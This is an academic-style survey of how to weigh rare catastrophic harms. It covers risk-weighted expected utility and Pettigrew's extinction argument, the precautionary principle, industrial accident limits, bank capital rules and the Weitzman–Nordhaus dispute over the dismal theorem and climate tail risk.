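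Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains the idea with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise will see none. The second reserve offers 50 species on average, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. Economists usually explain such choices by saying each extra unit is worth less than the one before. That can't explain Sheila's choice, because the hundredth new species pleases her as much as the first.

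To calculate *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU), put the possible outcomes in order from worst to best and call their utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. Let P₂ be the probability of getting at least u₂, P₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. Then

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The calculation starts from the worst outcome, the guaranteed minimum, and adds each possible improvement. The *risk function* r determines how much weight a chance of an improvement gets. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so the second reserve is worth 25 species to Sheila and she chooses the first.

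Now apply r(p) = p² to the two harms, counting each death as −1. Harm A has only one possible outcome, so its REU is −1,000. The worst outcome of B is −1,000,000, and the probability of doing better is 0.999. Since 0.999² is 0.998001, the REU of B is

−1,000,000 + 0.998001 × 1,000,000 = −1,999.

B is therefore almost twice as bad as A, although their expected losses are equal. A bad outcome with a small probability p gets a weight of 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which is nearly 2p. With r(p) = p³, the weight is about three times the probability. This is special weight in the strict sense, but it is modest, and it doesn't prevent recklessness, because a large enough harm can still outweigh any certain loss.

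The extra weight depends on how an outcome ranks among the possible outcomes, not on its size. Considered alone, a 1-in-1,000 chance that a bus crash kills ten people also counts double, as B does. But B counts for less when we consider other dangers at the same time. Suppose other disasters will kill between zero and nine million people, with a 10% chance of each whole number of millions, and B is independent of them. B might then add a million deaths to a good outcome, which the formula gives less weight, or to a bad one. With r(p) = p², B adds only 1,100 to the weighted loss, while A still adds 1,000. The wider the range of other possible losses, the closer B's figure comes to 1,000. A harm keeps nearly all of its double weight only if it would be much larger than that range, as human extinction would be.

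Risk aversion can also lead people to make worse choices when they consider decisions separately. Pettigrew imagines that Sheila must choose between two more reserves for the next day. One again offers 49 new species for certain. The other offers 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't, the reverse of the first day's gamble. If she takes the safe option both times, she sees 98 species, but the two gambles together would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, she will foresee this and take both gambles. That answer helps less when government departments make their decisions separately. Each could accept a lower expected value for the sake of certainty when their risks would have cancelled out.

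### Risk aversion and human extinction

Pettigrew argues that risk-averse people may care less than others about preventing human extinction, though one might expect them to care more. His target is *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that help ensure a long and good future for humanity. He considers a donor who can do nothing, give money to a Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction and improve the future, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity.

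In Pettigrew's model, the unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life, and there are four possible futures. The last column shows the weight each one gets with r(p) = p²:

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion very happy years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98% |
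| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 2% |
| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 5 million |

A gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other futures in proportion. This adds about a billion happy years in expectation, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But for someone with a risk function of p^k, with k above 1.5, the ranking reverses, making the Quiet End Foundation the best choice and the Happy Future Fund the worst. Pettigrew considers this degree of risk aversion moderate. At k = 1.5, Sheila would accept about 35 species for certain in place of a 50% chance of 100.

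The table shows that squaring the probabilities doubles the weight of the miserable future but divides the weight of the happy one by 100,000. If the donor only doubled the weight of the miserable future, the Happy Future Fund would still be far ahead. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore depends much more on giving little weight to an unlikely, enormous good than on giving extra weight to an unlikely, enormous harm.

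Pettigrew then argues that the conclusion may apply even to people who are not risk-averse. He imagines a climber roped to seven companions, who must decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. If she falls, everyone will be badly injured. Five of the eight climbers would choose to go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because a person whose decision could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and people in the future probably will be too, so a donor acting on their behalf should be cautious. Pettigrew doesn't say that anyone should hasten extinction. He leaves open whether to accept the argument or to reject the theory of value or morality that leads to it.

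Some critics reject this use of other people's attitudes to risk. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) instead explain the intuition that the climber should turn back by a duty not to expose others to significant risks of harm without their consent. They claim only that such a duty accounts more naturally for popular intuitions, not that it exists. It would also explain why many people think a doctor who doesn't know how cautious a patient is may still perform a risky but worthwhile operation if the patient has agreed to it.

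Future people raise a further difficulty, because present choices affect who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child now or wait ten years and have a different child. The first child would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to dislike risk. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to like risk. Waiting is better by the first child's attitude to risk, while having the first child is better by the second's. A parent who tries to follow the attitude of whichever child will exist therefore makes the wrong choice either way. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that the problem is general. He finds no known way of combining people's attitudes that respects them when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies.

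Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question whether a risk-averse donor would choose extinction. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a happy or mediocre one is better than shifting it to extinction. The donor could, for example, work to prevent permanent totalitarianism. Attempts to end humanity would also probably involve war, disease or extreme climate change, any of which could leave survivors in misery. This is a good practical objection to choosing extinction, but it doesn't justify the risk function.

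Another of their examples counts against the risk function. Suppose life on any planet has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worth −2, so humanity would prefer extinction, worth 0. But if it waits, it has a 50% chance of developing the technology to stop life from arising on a nearby planet too. Waiting ought to help, since the other planet's gamble is also undesirable, but the formula gives −2 for extinction now and −15.5 for waiting. Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet, from 30% to 15%, but it also halves the chance of a utopia, which lowers the result by more. Someone mainly concerned to prevent great suffering would wait, so Buchak's theory doesn't reliably give priority to preventing the worst harms.

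### Ruin and the precautionary principle

The argument from ruin does not depend on attitudes to risk. Suppose a civilization has a 0.1% chance of ruin every year. Its chance of surviving for n years is 0.999^n, which is 90% for a century, 37% for 1,000 years and less than 1% for 5,000. A risk that looks negligible in any one year will therefore probably destroy the civilization within 1,000 years. Harm B is equally likely to happen at least once in that time, but the survivors can recover from it, whereas ruin is permanent.

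Taleb, Read and colleagues use this argument to defend a strict rule in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). If people suspect that an action could cause severe worldwide harm to public health or the environment, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. The burden of proof falls on those who propose the action. The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, an international statement of principles, is much milder. It says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

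Taleb and colleagues apply their rule only to irreversible harms that can spread through a whole system. For local harms, which people can estimate from past data, they accept ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits. They put nuclear power closer to this second group because its harms are comparatively limited and well understood, but they would severely restrict genetically modified crops. They also argue that past experience should not reassure people, who can notice ordinary harms before they grow too large but would see evidence of ruin only when it was too late to act. For example, people misjudged the danger of a crash like that of 2008 because financial data had been stable from the 1980s onwards.

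The arithmetic of repeated risks is correct, but much of it concerns the size of the expected loss, not whether ruin deserves extra weight beyond that. With a constant 0.1% yearly risk, a civilization can expect to last about 1,000 years, and halving the risk doubles that to 2,000. Anyone who counts future years will already find that reduction extremely valuable. The argument also requires that the risk not fall too quickly. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the total chance of ruin stays below 0.2%, however long the civilization lasts. Taleb and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

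A second argument from Taleb and colleagues would justify absolute priority. They measure a harm by how much it destroys and for how long, so a harm that lasts for ever is infinite. Multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can balance. But the Earth will not remain habitable for ever, and Pettigrew's estimate of what extinction would destroy is enormous but finite. If the loss were infinite, the calculation would also give no reason to reduce a 10% chance of ruin before a one-in-a-trillion chance. Taleb and colleagues set aside ordinary natural risks because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for 3 billion years. That record shows only that the probability of ruin is very small, not that it is zero, so they too need to ignore some tiny probabilities and face the difficulties of setting a threshold.

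The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because precautions carry risks too, including catastrophic ones. Banning genetically modified crops may deprive poor countries of cheaper and more nutritious food. Giving up nuclear power may lead countries to burn more coal and warm the climate. A government might start a war as a precaution against a future attack. Sunstein says people think the principle gives clear advice because they overlook the risks of the precautions themselves.

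Taleb and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. On their view, a risk of famine cannot justify a risk of ruin, because a famine, however terrible, is not ruin. The objection is much harder to answer when both options threaten ruin. Pettigrew mentions virologists who make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory so that they can develop treatments and vaccines for mutations that might arise naturally. An altered virus could escape. Suppose this research would cut the yearly chance of ruin from a natural epidemic from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, but would add a 1-in-50,000 chance of ruin from an escape. The total chance of ruin would fall by more than half. A rule against any action that might cause ruin would forbid the research and leave humanity in greater danger. To decide well, people have to estimate the probabilities on both sides, which the precautionary principle was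 supposed to make unnecessary.

### Limits on industrial accidents

Safety regulators have had to choose how much weight to give large accidents. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk from a single industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts usually extend this benchmark to other death tolls by dividing the permitted frequency by ten when the toll is ten times as high. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants divided it by a hundred instead, so the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number killed. Local authorities could exceed the guideline if they justified doing so.

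| Deaths in one accident, at least | British benchmark, extended | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1 billion years |

Multiplying each death toll by its British frequency always gives 0.01 deaths a year, so larger accidents get no special weight. With the Dutch frequencies, the product falls from 0.0001 deaths a year to 0.00001 and then to 0.000001 as the toll rises. An accident that kills 1,000 people therefore counts as 10,000 times as bad as one that kills ten, although it kills only 100 times as many. This resembles the rule that squares the number of deaths, but the Dutch used it only to set a limit, so it did not commit them to accepting 9,999 single deaths to prevent an accident that would kill 100. A separate limit protected each person living near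 a plant.

The Dutch guideline can also be defended without giving large accidents extra weight. The permitted frequencies form a heavy tail with an exponent of 1 under the British benchmark and 2 under the Dutch guideline. If a plant's risks followed the British line exactly, each tenfold increase in the largest possible accident would add about 0.023 expected deaths a year, however large that accident already was, so the total would depend on a maximum that the regulator might not know. Under the Dutch line, all accidents that kill ten or more people would add up to only 0.0002 expected deaths a year, even with no maximum. A regulator who considered only expected loss could therefore prefer the Dutch line because the total depends much less on the unknown maximum.

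Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff criticized all such formulas in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), arguing that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how much an accident harms society. A train crash may kill many people but have little effect beyond their families and friends, because people understand railways. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and helped turn the American public against nuclear power. Slovic and his colleagues explained such reactions partly by what people infer from an accident about future ones. They recommended modeling these wider consequences directly instead of raising the number of deaths to some power.

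Even a small accident can be bad news because it can sharply raise the estimated risk of further accidents. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a new kind of plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years, but think there is a 10% chance that they have missed a flaw and the true rate is once in 100 years. Their overall estimate is about one accident in 900 years. If an accident happens in the first year, the probability of a flaw rises from 10% to about 92%, and the estimate rises to about one accident in 110 years. Even if the accident killed nobody, the expected loss from every similar plant is now about eight times as high. One more train crash would hardly change the estimated rate of train crashes, because that estimate is based on more than a century of records.

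This criticism counts against using the death toll to decide how much extra weight an accident deserves. People may still fear an unfamiliar technology more than the evidence warrants. But if an accident reveals a flaw or causes a costly shutdown elsewhere, an estimate of expected loss should include those further losses.

### Why banks hold capital against unexpected losses

Banks separate the losses they expect from the much larger ones they might suffer in a bad year. To estimate the expected loss on a loan, they multiply the probability that the borrower will default by the share of the debt they would lose and the amount outstanding. A bank with 10,000 mortgages of $100,000 each, a 1% yearly chance of default and a 40% loss on each default expects to lose $4 million a year. Because this harm is predictable, the bank treats it as a cost of doing business. It charges enough interest to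 cover the loss and sets money aside as *provisions*.

If the defaults were independent, the bank would need little more, because even in the worst year in a thousand it would lose only about $5.3 million. But a recession can make many borrowers default together. International rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore use a formula in which a shared economic factor affects every loan. For mortgages like these, it gives a default rate of about 11% in the worst year in a thousand, and a loss of about $44 million. Provisions alone would leave the bank insolvent in such a year, so it must cover the remaining loss of about $40 million with *capital*, which is mostly money from its shareholders that can absorb losses.

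Two banks with the same expected loss can therefore need very different amounts of capital, and capital is expensive. In this sense, the rules give rare, large losses more weight than their expected size. They do so because a bank whose losses exceed its capital fails and cannot wait for better years to make up for them. The extra weight is limited, because the formula estimates how much a bank could lose in the worst year in a thousand and ignores how much more it could lose in an even rarer year.

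Reserves can protect against a bad year only if money can repair the loss. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the banks' formula to AI systems that act on their own. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage could spread. They show that if many such systems depend on the same model, adding more of them does not spread the risk, because one fault can affect them all. For irreversible harms, they prove that neither detecting the harm nor trying to undo it can replace prevention, assuming that no review could stop the harmful action before it happened.

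## What happens to the calculation when the worst case has no known limit?

An expected loss is easy to calculate if the largest losses are so improbable that they barely affect the result. If the distribution of losses has a heavy tail, however, the result can depend on where people assume the losses stop.

Take the power law from earlier, P(loss exceeds x) = (L/x)^a, and suppose that no loss can exceed a ceiling H. The probability density at a loss of size x is then about a × L^a / x^(a+1). Multiplying it by x gives the contribution of losses of that size to the mean. Adding up the contributions from L to H gives

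mean loss ≈ [a/(1 − a)] × L^a × H^(1−a)

if a is below 1 and H is much larger than L. The mean keeps growing as the ceiling rises. Here are some figures with L set at 1,000 deaths, including exponents of 1 and above, which need slightly different formulas:

| Tail exponent a | Mean loss, ceiling of 10 million | Mean loss, ceiling of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| 1.5 | about 2,970 | about 3,000 |
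| 1.1 | about 6,600 | about 8,200 |
| 1 | about 9,200 | about 13,800 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 1 million |

As in the St Petersburg game, the mean depends on whether the probabilities fall faster than the losses grow. If a is 3, losses between 2,000 and 4,000 deaths contribute a quarter as much to the mean as losses between 1,000 and 2,000, and the contributions of larger losses soon become negligible. If a is 0.5, each such range contributes about 1.4 times as much as the one before, so the last range below the ceiling contributes most. With a ceiling of 10 million deaths, losses above 1 million make up about 2% of events and 69% of the mean.

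Past events may not reveal which ceiling is right. Even if the true ceiling is 1 billion deaths, fewer than 1% of events kill more than 10 million people, so a record of fifty events has about a 64% chance of containing none that large. Two statisticians could agree on that record and on the exponent, yet differ by a factor of ten on the expected loss because one assumes a ceiling of 10 million and the other assumes 1 billion.

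The ceiling matters for more values of the exponent a if badness grows faster than the number of deaths. If badness grows as x^b, where x is the number of deaths, expected badness rises without limit as the ceiling rises unless a is larger than b. For example, if badness is the square of the death toll, expected badness rises without limit even when a is 1.5.

### How limited data make a tail heavy

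So far we have assumed that the exponent is known. Usually people have to estimate the whole distribution from a limited record, which leaves them with *structural uncertainty*, or uncertainty about the distribution itself. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved that this uncertainty can produce a heavy tail even when the underlying process has a thin one. He called this result the *dismal theorem*.

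His model has two dates, the present and a time about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption, after subtracting the damage from climate change, is C. He asks how much society should give up now to guarantee one extra unit then. The answer depends on *marginal utility*, the benefit of a little more consumption, which is greater for people who have less. He sets marginal utility equal to C^−η, where η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a common choice, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%.

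Suppose that the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. With η at 2, expected marginal utility is e^(2s²), which is finite as long as people know s. It is about 1.6 when s is 0.5, about 7 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 80 trillion when s is 4.

In practice, people have to infer the spread, s, from a limited number of observations, which represent scientific and economic studies in the model. Weitzman assumes that, before seeing any data, people give each value of s a probability proportional to s^−k. A wide spread makes any particular observation less likely, so each observation multiplies the relative probability of a very large s by about 1/s. After n observations, the probability of a large s falls off as s^−(n+k).

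If n + k is 100, a value of s twice as large is about 10^30 times less probable. But doubling s from 5 to 10 also multiplies expected marginal utility by about 10^65, and further doublings multiply it by far more. Expected marginal utility averaged over all possible values of s is therefore infinite. More observations make the probabilities fall faster, but no finite number of them makes the average finite.

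The uncertainty about s also changes the forecast of consumption. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a result more than three standard deviations above the mean is only 0.13%, a figure Conte and Kelly (2021) use to show how rare tail events are. Someone who has to estimate the spread from five observations should instead use a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has a heavy tail. With four degrees of freedom, the chance of a result more than three units from the centre in one direction is about 2%, and the chance of one more than ten units away is about 1 in 3,500. Under the normal distribution, the chance of a result more than ten units away is below 1 in 10^23.

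The theorem holds for almost any starting distribution, not only the bell curve. It holds even for one with a definite worst case, because that worst case gets worse as the unknown spread increases.

### A price on civilization

Weitzman had to impose a limit from outside the data to get a finite answer. He used the figure for civilization mentioned earlier, which he modelled on the value of a statistical life. If workers will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death in return for 1% more consumption that year, they are trading risk for consumption at a rate of 100 years' consumption per death, which is roughly what studies of such choices find. The corresponding figure for a society, V, is the rate at which it would give up consumption to reduce the risk of losing civilization, or all life on Earth.

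Choosing V fixes the lowest level of consumption that the calculation considers. With η at 2, that level is 1/(1 + V), so a V of 100 stops the calculation at a consumption loss of about 99%, and a V of 1,000 stops it at about 99.9%. Marginal utility then peaks at about 10,000 in the first case and 1 million in the second.

The model also implies that, when η is 2, a society should pay a share qV/(1 + qV) of its consumption to remove a probability q of catastrophe. For a 0.5% risk, that share is 83% if V is 1,000, which is the figure Weitzman reports. It would be 33% if V were 100 and 98% if V were 10,000. Nobody has a good way to choose among these values, and Weitzman thinks even 100 may be much too low for a whole civilization.

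Under the full dismal theorem, for any fixed amount of data, the value of a guaranteed extra unit in the future grows without limit as V increases. But for any fixed V, enough data would eventually make the tail unimportant. The importance of the tail in a particular case therefore depends on whether people have learned enough about the harm to make up for how bad it could be.

On this basis, Weitzman found climate change more worrying than the other possible disasters he listed, which included pandemics, nuclear proliferation, asteroids and runaway computer systems. The risk is better understood for asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about how often large ones hit the Earth. He was also much less worried about genetically modified crops than Taleb and his colleagues were. He reasoned that natural selection has already tested countless mutations, whereas nothing in the Earth's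 history resembles the large, sudden release of greenhouse gases now under way.

### How likely is extreme warming?

*Climate sensitivity* is the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C and said it could not rule out much higher values. For each of the 22 studies behind that statement, Weitzman took the value that climate sensitivity had a 5% chance of exceeding. These values averaged 7°C. He put the chance that climate sensitivity is above 10°C at about 1%.

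Next he allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming itself could release, such as those from thawing permafrost. Climate sensitivity equals 1.2/(1 − g), where 1.2°C is the warming without any feedbacks and g is their combined strength. Research on Antarctic ice cores suggested that these releases would add about 0.067 to g. That would raise a sensitivity of 3°C to 3.6°C, but it would raise one of 10°C to 22.6°C. After rounding, he assumed a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

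His best-known critic was William Nordhaus, the economist who built DICE, a widely used model of the costs of climate change. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus argued that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover most kinds of uncertainty. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he also criticized the climate estimates for averaging the upper limits of different studies. If one study has ten observations and another has 10,000, this gives the small study as much influence as the large one. The right method is to combine the evidence first and then find the upper limit, which will usually be lower.

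Weitzman (2009) replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that the 22 studies used different models and methods, so treating them as repeated samples of one quantity would be a mistake too. He accepted that the chance of more than 10°C might be 2% instead of 5%, but thought 2% was still alarming.

Later evidence has moved the estimates in Nordhaus's direction. In 2013 the IPCC judged a climate sensitivity above 6°C very unlikely, which it defines as a probability of at most 10%. Its 2021 assessment narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C and the very likely range, which has a probability of at least 90%, to 2°C to 5°C. If the remaining 10% splits evenly between the two ends, there is a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds about 5°C, not 7°C. The same permafrost adjustment raises that 5°C to about 7°C, instead of 11.5°C. The tail is thinner than it looked in 2009, but the IPCC has not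 named a maximum.

Higher emissions also increase the chance of extreme warming proportionally more than they increase the median. In a 2015 table by Gernot Wagner and Weitzman, which Frank reproduces, raising the final concentration of greenhouse gases from 550 to 700 parts per million increases median warming from 2.5°C to 3.4°C and the chance of more than 6°C from 3% to 11%.

Nordhaus also looked for an upper limit on climate sensitivity. In 400,000 years of Antarctic ice, carbon dioxide and temperature rise and fall together. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, which accounts for part of that link, so attributing all of it to the warming effect of carbon dioxide overestimates sensitivity. Nordhaus used this overestimate as the limit and proposed ignoring sensitivities above about 12°C.

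Another limit comes from the speed of warming. Climate sensitivity describes the warming after the climate has fully adjusted, and a more sensitive climate takes much longer to adjust. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, uses a simple model in which warming at any given date has a maximum, however high the sensitivity, and that maximum grows with the square root of time. If the maximum is 5°C a century after carbon dioxide doubles, a sensitivity of 3°C would have produced 2.4°C of warming by then, and a sensitivity of 20°C only 4.4°C. The maximum would not reach 10°C until four centuries after the doubling.

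### How much would people lose?

A limit on temperature does not establish a limit on harm, because nobody has observed a modern economy under 10°C of warming. Economists instead extrapolate from formulas fitted to small temperature changes. In DICE, the share of output lost depends on the square of the warming, and Millner notes that 5°C reduces output by only 6.5%. If the same formula holds at higher temperatures, 10°C reduces output by about 22%, and even 20°C leaves almost half of it intact. He also cites a later estimate by Weitzman that replaces the square with a power of about 6.7. With that power and the same loss at 5°C, the loss at 10°C is about 88%. Existing data cannot settle which formula is closer to the truth.

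Millner objects that standard formulas of this kind never reduce consumption to zero, even at temperatures that would boil human blood. If some temperature could reduce consumption to zero, and there is any chance of reaching it, expected marginal utility becomes infinite again for standard values of η. Cutting off the temperature distribution therefore removes the infinity only if people also know that society would survive the hottest possible climate.

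Nordhaus tried to measure the tail of economic losses using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He found that output per head fell by more than 50% in 1.1% of country-years. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for all large declines, but about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail is not heavy enough for the dismal theorem to apply, because with an exponent of 3 the theorem would require risk aversion (η) of at least 4, which is more than people normally show.

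That threshold looks too high. If 1/C has a tail exponent of a, the expected value of C^−η is infinite when η equals a, so with an exponent of 3, an η of 3 is enough. The usual η of 2 is still below Nordhaus's estimate of 2.4, but he gives that estimate a standard error of 0.75 and says that this understates the uncertainty. His data also cover countries that could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid while they recovered, whereas after a global collapse there would be nobody outside to help.

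### Would anyone pay an unlimited amount?

The objection that has held up best concerns the utility function. When η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that might hit the Earth and reduce consumption to zero, and that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under the standard formula, society should pay however small the probability of a collision, even if it is 10^−1,000,000. This willingness to pay is recklessness about harms, and it results from a formula economists chose largely for convenience. Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus recommends treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

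Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount. He argued that people can easily remove the infinity by limiting utility or cutting off the tail, but that the resulting finite number depends heavily on how they do it. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his models, including DICE. If that function gives absurd results for extreme losses, conclusions from DICE also depend on an unreliable assumption.

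Millner thinks this first claim is too strong. He considers a utility function with an extra constant that keeps marginal utility finite even at zero consumption. Under a very heavy-tailed distribution, raising the constant from 0.001 to 1 lowers the value of a certain extra unit in the future by a factor of about 100 million. Increases above 1 make little difference. Some reasonable-looking choices of the constant therefore do remove the sensitivity, but anyone who makes such a choice has to defend it as a judgement about how bad the worst outcomes are, and it has the same drawbacks as any other limit on how bad outcomes can be.

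A limit also lets people ignore sufficiently improbable events when they rank policies. It has to be fairly low to be useful, because a very high limit lets them ignore only events with minute probabilities.

The worst case may be unboundedly bad for society as a whole even if there is a limit to how bad it is for each individual. Millner shows this by adding up the utilities of people with different attitudes to risk. In a simplified version of his argument, half the population gives zero consumption a badness of 2, a quarter gives it 4, an eighth gives it 8, and so on. Each person's figure is finite, but the average is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which is infinite. Among eight billion people the series would stop after about 33 terms, and the single most fearful person would count for about as much as the four billion least fearful. The result requires a common scale for comparing different people's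 utilities, which many economists reject. Still, it shows that surveying a sample of the public on what they would pay may miss the people whose answers matter most to the total.

Millner adds that the standard model leaves out changes in population. It uses the average utility of whoever is alive, even though a catastrophe that reduced consumption to almost nothing would leave few people or none. He prefers to add up how far each person's utility exceeds a fixed positive level. Under this method, extinction contributes zero instead of minus infinity, and catastrophes have less influence on the total.

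### Choosing a policy

The dismal theorem puts a value on one extra unit of future consumption but doesn't determine the best policy, so several economists argued that an infinite value for the first unit has little practical importance. Suppose there is a 1% chance that future consumption will be zero, and otherwise it will be 1. The first unit that society sets aside for the future has infinite value because it might go to people with nothing. But once society has set something aside, everyone will have something, and further units have finite values. With η at 2 and no discounting, the best amount to set aside is about 13% of present consumption.

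Millner replies that no such safe store exists for climate change. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that people could cut emissions sharply and still face some risk of catastrophe. He therefore extends the theorem to policies that reduce the risk without removing it. In a simple model of climate feedbacks, long-run warming has a tail exponent of 1. If η is 2 and damage follows the DICE formula, badness grows with the square of the warming. That power of 2 is greater than the tail exponent, so expected badness is infinite unless a policy makes the tail thinner. An η of 1.5 is enough for this result, or about 1.15 with the steeper damage formula.

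Nordhaus observes that if no policy could stop the largest asteroids, their effects would be the same whatever people chose and so would not affect the comparison between policies. A harm with an enormous expected loss may therefore deserve no spending if nothing can be done about the worst cases.

People might also wait to see how sensitive the climate is and then adjust their response. Weitzman thought this would be difficult, because about 35% of the carbon dioxide people add to the atmosphere remains there after a century, and about 20% after 1,000 years. By the time people had clear evidence of a disaster, they might be unable to avoid it.

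### What remains without the infinity

The result is infinite only if marginal utility has no limit, people have no knowledge that caps the losses, and their initial beliefs give enough probability to very large spreads. Each of these assumptions is open to dispute. Millner notes, for instance, that another standard way of choosing initial beliefs would make large spreads exponentially improbable. In the bell-curve example, the result would still be infinite under those beliefs, because e^(2s²) grows faster than the probabilities shrink, but a firm upper limit on s would make it finite.

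If the infinite result is set aside, Nordhaus and Weitzman are closer than their exchange suggests. Nordhaus distinguishes two ways in which extreme events can dominate a decision. Suppose that planners set a minimum distance between buildings and a fault line, first considering only earthquakes likely to happen once in a century, then including rarer ones. If the recommended distance rises from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000 and never settles, there is no best policy, which he calls *strong tail dominance*. If it settles slowly, the rare earthquakes still matter a great deal, which he calls *weak tail dominance*. He found no proof of strong tail dominance for climate change. But Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, also concluded that no universal rule determines when to rely on cost–benefit analysis. Weitzman wanted economists to keep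 using it, while testing many assumptions about extreme losses and admitting when the results depend on them.

Weak dominance is enough to change the numbers considerably. The IPCC uses "extremely unlikely" to mean a probability of at most 5%. *why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes in that category. Most of the risks that people insure against, such as car crashes, would also count as extremely unlikely.

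Frank reports a calculation by Simon Dietz that shows the effect with losses capped at 99% of consumption. Dietz estimated the damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide in a world that stabilized greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million. The average was $224 or $378, depending on how he weighted future people and poorer ones. With the weighting that gave $224, there was a 5% chance that the damage was below $4.49. A US government estimate from the same model was about $43, but it used a different discount rate, so the tail explains only part of the gap. The choice of weights also matters here, since it moves the average from $224 to $378, and this counts against Weitzman's suggestion that uncertainty about catastrophes matters more than the debate over discounting.

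None of this requires special weight. A higher ceiling raises the expected loss itself, while each death counts the same as before.

When the ceiling is unknown, an analyst can assign probabilities to possible ceilings instead of abandoning the calculation or choosing the lower figure. Suppose a is 0.5, and the analyst gives a 90% probability to a ceiling of 10 million deaths and a 10% probability to a ceiling of 1 billion. The expected loss is 100,000 deaths under the lower ceiling and 1 million under the higher one, which gives a weighted average of 190,000. The higher ceiling accounts for more than half of that total, even though it is less likely. Research that ruled it out would cut the estimate almost in half, even if it revealed nothing about the causes of smaller losses.

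Even if the worst case has a ceiling, the expected loss can be infinite when there is no limit on how high that ceiling might be. Suppose the analyst gives 90% to a ceiling of 10 million, 9% to 1 billion, 0.9% to 100 billion, and so on, with each ceiling a hundred times as high and a tenth as likely. If the expected loss is 100,000 under the first ceiling and grows tenfold with each higher one, every ceiling adds 90,000 to the overall expected loss, and the total is infinite. For deaths among people now alive, the total is finite because the ceiling can't exceed the world's population. When an agent causes the harm, the highest ceiling to include depends on what that agent could become capable of.

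## Do past wars show a limit to how large a harm can get?

No harm can kill more people than are alive, but the limit for a particular harm may be much lower. Wars are a natural place to look for such a limit, because historians have estimated death tolls for wars from the past two thousand years. If wars could not exceed a certain size, the largest ones might cluster just below it.

### Richardson's two patterns

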